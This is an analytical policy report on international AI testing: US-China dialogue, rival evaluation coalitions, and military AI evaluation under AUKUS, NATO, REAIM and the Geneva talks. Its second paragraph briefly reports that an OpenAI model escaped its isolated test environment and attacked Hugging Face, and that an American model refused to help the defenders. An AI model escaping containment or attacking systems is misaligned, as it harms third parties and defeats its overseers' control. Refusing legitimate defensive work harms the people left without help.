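The two governments were meanwhile talking directly. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details. China's account stressed human control. (Military decisions also came up.)

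Even a channel for incidents needs a small standard, because officials have to agree on what counts as an incident, what to report, and how serious it must be before someone calls. A case from the summer shows why they might need such a channel. During a test, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. After an American model refused to help the site's defenders, they turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model.

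Several Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work and perhaps linked to the UN. A proposal at one session was based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed how their ships should behave near each other while remaining enemies. Under the AI version, countries would use the same terms and tests and recognise each other's results, without changing their own laws.

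Graylin also gives reasons for scepticism. Beijing gives up little by making these offers, and in return it mainly asks Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. Chinese participants doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Graylin still favours trying, because jointly recognised tests would give each side a new way to check on the other.

### Cause, symptom or sideshow

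The view that coalitions cause the split explains the events of 2026 better than it explains WAICO's origins. Even before Pax Silica existed, China had strong reasons to build its own organisation. But the draft letter and the talk of trusted partners made it harder for countries to stay neutral. This pressure could eventually affect testing, for example if the United States gave access to its models only to countries that avoided Chinese evaluators. No reported version of either scheme includes such a condition.

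If coalitions only reflect an older rivalry, opening them up would change less than critics hope. The record since 2018 mostly supports this view, as does China's decision to launch its own initiative just before attending the Bletchley summit. The rivalry explains less well why researchers in Shanghai and London test AI models for hacking ability in such similar ways. They seem to be solving the same technical problem and drawing on many of the same published papers.

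A third view is that talks between Washington and Beijing matter more than either coalition. The UN panel's figures give this view some support, since American and Chinese institutions produced nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2025. If the two governments agreed on one hacking test, those institutions could use it whatever WAICO or the G7 did. But the talks have produced no published test. An agreement between two countries that export models would also give the countries that import them no say in which dangers it covered.

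The third view is the most useful for understanding what might prevent a split in testing, though the second better explains why there are two camps. Coalitions matter mainly for the countries caught between them.

### When keeping a rival out is the purpose

Defenders of small coalitions can reply that excluding China is sometimes the purpose, because the Network's members don't want a rival's intelligence service to read their most dangerous results. They also wouldn't want to give secret test tasks to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which could train its own models on them. The Chinese government could make the same argument against sharing tests of Chinese models with American institutes.

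This is a good reason to keep tasks and dangerous results secret, but not methods, which the Network already publishes. American and Chinese testers could each run the same public tasks on open models in their own countries and compare scores without revealing anything secret.

The argument also does not justify the State Department's draft letter. Kazakhstan has no seat in the Network and no access to its secret tasks, so making it leave WAICO would not protect those tasks.

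## Military AI: AUKUS, NATO and the UN

Secrecy matters even more when an AI system is part of a weapon. Almost everyone benefits when a tester reports publicly that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Tigrinya, but if an army reports publicly that its software can't recognise a tank under a certain kind of netting, an enemy could use that netting to hide its tanks.

Military testers also have to expect an enemy who tries to make the system fail. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, gives an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent days training an AI sensor to detect Marines walking towards it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the sensor undetected. Two somersaulted most of the way, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, although the sensor would have scored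 very well in a test with Marines who walked normally.

Allies who fight together depend on systems they didn't build. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Patriot had passed American tests, but the British crew needed to know how it would classify their aircraft that day.

### What civil rules leave out

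The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that a company sells, or an army uses, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The main reasons given in the Act's recitals are that EU treaties leave national security to each member state and that international law is a better framework for rules about lethal force.

The EU AI Act's military exemption applies only to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act covers the police version. If an army lends its drone software to a civilian rescue service, the Act covers that use too. But software that only armies use needs no conformity assessment under the Act, however dangerous it is.

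South Korea's AI law has a similar exclusion, and the UN's scientific panel may study only civilian AI. During the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, two civil society groups held an event on such exceptions, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Armies can still use ISO/IEC standards, and the same statistics apply to military and civil systems. But the committees write the standards with civil products in mind, and few of those have to work under radio jamming.

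### What AUKUS has tested

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first pillar will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II is for sharing other military technology, including AI and autonomy, undersea systems and electronic warfare. The three governments have announced several trials:

| Trial | What the allies tried | What they exchanged or reported |
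|---|---|---|
| England, April 2023 | Drones and ground vehicles working together to find and track military targets | They exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight |
| South Australia, late 2023 | Robotic vehicles under attack from jamming, lasers and false navigation signals | They looked for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit |
| Announced August 2024 | AI-equipped drones that helped operators find targets on the ground | They aimed to shorten the time between spotting a target and responding |
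| Eastern Australia, autumn 2024 | Uncrewed vessels and aircraft from all three countries | They practised operating them together and sharing maritime data |

The 2023 exchange of models went further than any of the Network's joint exercises, in which the institutes tested models with public weights. It came only 19 months after the AUKUS announcement. This is good evidence that three close allies can share sensitive software quickly.

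The trial is weaker evidence that the three governments can evaluate the software together. The official announcements don't include detection rates, false alarm rates or a procedure that another country could repeat. The governments may well have shared these privately, but a reader can't tell whether they used a common test method or only attended the same trial.

Retraining models in flight also creates a problem for testers. It could be very useful if the enemy repaints its vehicles, but the retrained model is no longer the one that passed the test. As with updates to civil models, allies would have to agree on which changes need a new test.

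### Shared software for finding submarines

The most specific AI project that the AUKUS defence ministers have described is for hunting submarines. In a joint statement in December 2023, they said the three countries would put common AI algorithms on several systems, including the P-8A patrol aircraft, to process data from each nation's sonobuoys.

A sonobuoy is a floating sensor that an aircraft drops into the sea. It picks up underwater sound and sends it back by radio. A crew may have to monitor many buoys at once and pick out the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of fishing boats, whales and waves. An algorithm can sort the recordings faster and direct the crew to the most suspicious sounds.

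All three countries fly the P-8A, so they can run the same software on it. But even close allies have reasons to hold back some of their recordings, because these reveal how well a navy can hear and whose submarines it has followed. An algorithm trained mainly on American recordings might do badly with Australian buoys in warmer water, so the allies would have to test it on recordings from all three countries. The ministers did not say how they would do this or what error rate they would accept.

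### Export controls and the position in late 2026

US arms export rules were a serious obstacle to this kind of work. They cover technical data as well as weapons, so an American engineer could need a licence to explain a software fault to an Australian colleague. Since September 2024, an exemption has let approved companies and agencies in the three countries share many items without individual licences. Australia and the United Kingdom changed their own rules to match.

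The exemption excludes a list of technologies. Earlier American defence trade treaties with the two countries also had exclusions, which covered items specific to automatic target recognition for groups of autonomous systems. The allies tested something very close to this in England in 2023. A government can therefore approve a joint trial while its export officials still restrict what the engineers may tell each other about the results.

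The three AUKUS countries continued their trials in October 2026, testing autonomous and crewed systems at sea off Southern California (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*). Funding for new ideas is modest. A maritime innovation challenge awarded A$6.2 million to three companies (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026, *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced*).

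*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, credits Pillar II with important mechanisms for cooperation and experiments, but says people will judge it by whether it delivers. Edel's *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026) similarly describes AUKUS as scaffolding that still has to prove it "can bear weight". Neither judgement is specifically about evaluation, but both fit AUKUS's record on it. The allies have shown that they can run trials, but they have published nothing to show that they accept one another's results.

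Two of the three AUKUS members, Britain and the United States, have meanwhile started a separate project. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a partnership between a British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office to develop "trusted and interoperable" AI and autonomous systems. If the partnership produces a common test, Australia will have to adopt it later or negotiate to join, even though AUKUS has only three members.

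### NATO's review board

NATO has to reach agreement among 32 members, many more than AUKUS has. Its 2021 AI strategy set six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. In October 2022, defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice.

The board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO hoped to finish by the end of that year. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 still listed an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI as something to build. Its public summary contains no test procedure or pass mark.

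A manufacturer with good records could earn a certificate based on the six principles even if its software fails to recognise a tank in fog. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limit.

NATO has long written more exact standards for other equipment. STANAG 4569, for example, sets levels of protection for people inside armoured vehicles. Each level specifies threats such as a type of bullet, its speed and the distance of the shot, and a companion document explains how to run the tests. Manufacturers worldwide advertise the level their vehicles reach, while armies don't disclose where the armour is weak. The standard shows that a public method can work with secret results, although a bullet is much easier to specify than the next disguise an enemy will use.

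### Declarations on military AI

Several wider groups have also adopted texts on military AI. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. It is not legally binding, but it asks states to give each military AI system a well-defined use and put it through "appropriate and rigorous testing".

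An inspector could check whether an army has written down what a system is for and kept records of its tests. But the declaration doesn't define "rigorous", so two armies could use very different tests and both claim to follow it.

The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, revised the same year, sets a stricter requirement than the one the United States asked its partners to endorse. It requires evidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers would have to let people try to defeat the weapon.

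The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. When the third summit closed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed its final text, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states. More than 60 had endorsed the Seoul text, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

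The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel did not sign. The United States had endorsed the Seoul text, and its absence this time split both AUKUS and NATO. Australia and the United Kingdom signed, as did 24 of NATO's 32 members, but Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia, did not.

The A Coruña text has 20 principles, which mention risk assessment, robust testing and operator training. They also encourage states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", a condition under which a state could share nothing and still comply. RSIS also notes that the text left out three of the five core recommendations from the process's own expert commission, and doubts that there will be another summit.

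The UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI have much broader support but even less detail. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons that set up more consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Later that month, 159 states supported one on military AI in general, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Neither resolution contains a test, but the votes show that most governments want to discuss military AI at the UN, which matters to those that AUKUS and NATO will never invite.

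### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The most detailed universal text comes from Geneva, where parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The convention's 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent 30 days over three years on a draft that could become part of a treaty or a weaker instrument.

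In the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a lethal autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Several of the draft's measures could become tests:

- **Switching off.** States should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time. A tester could give the order while jamming the radio link and measure how long the weapon takes to stop.
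- **Changing its own mission.** The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use. A tester could compare its limits before and after a long exercise.
- **Predictable effects.** The draft prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. A tester could ask the commander to predict what the weapon will hit, run the exercise and compare.
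- **Realistic trials.** States should test and evaluate the weapon, including through realistic simulations of its use.

The draft sets no time limit in seconds and no maximum error rate for predictions, but it is still closer to a set of evaluation requirements than the Hiroshima code's broad action on testing.

The definition also raises a question about testing. Before the group adopted its report in September 2026, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that a weapon's capability counts, regardless of what its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, he rejected definitions based on a system's "primary function".

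Suppose a manufacturer sells a drone that requires an operator's approval before each shot, but a software setting can remove that requirement. By the chair's reading, the drone is probably an autonomous weapon, because it can fire without approval. A tester who didn't change the setting would miss this. Military testers would therefore need rules on capability elicitation, just as civil testers do.

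Critics doubt that the proposed testing would work. *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues that simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, meaning those that always do the same thing in the same situation. On this view, testers could not reliably use simulations to check more complex systems.

The objection is slightly overstated, because testers can repeat a simulation many times to measure how often a weapon that behaves differently each time goes wrong. But repetition won't reveal a situation that nobody thought to simulate. DARPA's engineers could have simulated walking Marines a thousand times without learning that a Marine disguised as a fir tree could fool the system. Field trials with people who try to fool the system would catch some of these failures, and the draft would be stronger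 if it required them.

The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limits "are understood". The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair softened this in September to ensuring that they can be understood, because understanding is hard to guarantee. A state can show that an officer understands a weapon by questioning the officer, but it is much less clear how it would show that someone could understand it.

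The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, while Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control weapons, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

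When the full conference met in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. They failed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Whether any future accord would be legally binding is still undecided.

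The universal process has produced the most testable text, with the main military powers taking part. But any one government can block the text from going further, and none has promised to run any of the tests.

### American and Chinese statements on human control

The United States and China have also made statements outside these groups. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

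The second commitment is weaker, although it sounds broader, because it only requires humans to be "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved in the decision. The 2024 wording at least requires human control over one specific decision.

Each government could test whether officers control its own system by running an exercise in which the software sometimes raises a false alarm. It would count how often officers notice the error before they approve a strike. If they approve a strike after nearly every false alarm, they don't have meaningful control. Neither government is likely to show the other its results, especially for nuclear weapons, but they could still agree to run such exercises and describe the method, which would give the statements some content.

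### How three allies could accept each other's software

Suppose Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States want to use a British program that marks enemy armoured vehicles in drone video for an officer, who then decides whether to fire. Australia and the United States need to know how well the program works before their soldiers rely on it.

The allies have to share both of the program's error rates, the share of armoured vehicles it misses and the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly marks, along with the conditions in which they measured them. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because the proportion of correct marks depends on how many vehicles of each kind are in the area. Suppose the program detects 90 percent of armoured vehicles and wrongly marks 2 percent of civilian ones. In an area with 200 armoured vehicles and 800 civilian ones, it will mark about 180 armoured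 vehicles and 16 civilian ones, so 92 percent of its marks will be correct. In an area with 20 armoured vehicles and 980 civilian ones, it will mark about 18 armoured vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so slightly more than half of its marks will be wrong.

They also need many images, especially of things the program must never mark, such as ambulances. If a program makes no mistakes on n independent images, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. With 1,000 images of ambulances, one ally can show at best that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. Armies have a good reason to test together, because three allies with 1,000 different images each can show that the rate is below about 0.1 percent if the program makes no mistakes on any of them.

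The allies could test the British program without showing each other their images. The United Kingdom could send a sealed copy that runs but hides its code. Australia and the United States could run it on their own images, using computers with no outside connection, and send back only the number of hits and errors.

The failures are harder to keep private. If the program misses tanks under wet netting, the Australians have to know before they send soldiers into a wet forest. They need a clear warning, though not the pictures that revealed the problem. They also need to know exactly which version passed and whether anyone has retrained it since.

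| | Shared among the three allies | Published for all states |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Enemy vehicles, distances, weather and likely disguises | Common terms and a form for describing any such task |
| Test images | Each ally keeps its own and tests a sealed program on them | A practice set with retired vehicles |
| Scores | Error rates for each condition | Formulas, and rules for reporting uncertainty |
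| Failures | Conditions in which soldiers should not use the program | A rule that testers must try to fool the system |
| Changes | The approved version and notice of any retraining | Rules on when to test again |

Even then, the allies might not approve the program for the same uses. The United Kingdom and Australia are parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires legal reviews of new weapons, but the United States is not. Each ally could accept the others' measurements and still decide for itself whether the errors are tolerable.

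### Whether methods can be universal while results stay secret

The table supports the idea that every country could use the same test methods while allies keep the results to themselves. Armoured vehicle testing already works roughly this way under the NATO standard. Publishing the formula for an error rate doesn't reveal any system's weaknesses. An army outside any alliance could use the methods in the published column to test software it wants to buy.

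But governments would have to be careful about which details they publish. Suppose the allies announce that the program detects 80 percent of vehicles on average across four equally common conditions, and 92, 92 and 90 percent in three of them. Anyone can work out that it detects only 46 percent in the fourth (4 × 80 − 92 − 92 − 90). If the fourth condition is wet netting, an enemy learns that the program misses more than half of the vehicles under it. A full list of test conditions can also help an enemy find conditions that the allies did not test.

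Sharing a better test method also helps an enemy build better weapons, a problem civil testers rarely face. An army might gladly publish a way to measure how often software mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, since its own medics would be safer if every army used it. It has much less reason to publish its best test of whether software can detect camouflaged targets. Methods for testing whether a weapon spares civilians and can be stopped are therefore good candidates for a universal text, while some methods for measuring how well a weapon fights will probably stay within alliances, along with the results.

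Some of the public material already exists. During the September talks in Geneva, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran workshops on realistic scenarios in which armies might use autonomous weapons, with legal questions for each. The scenarios are for lawyers rather than engineers, but a government could turn one into an exercise for its own weapons and publish it without revealing its weapons' score.

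But if the results are secret, those who most need assurance, such as a small country with foreign drones overhead, can read the method and still not know whether anyone followed it. The allies could confirm that an independent military tester had run the ambulance test, and publish how many images it used and whether the program passed, without saying which images caused trouble. That would be more than any of the declarations now ask for, but the small country would still have to take the allies' word for it.
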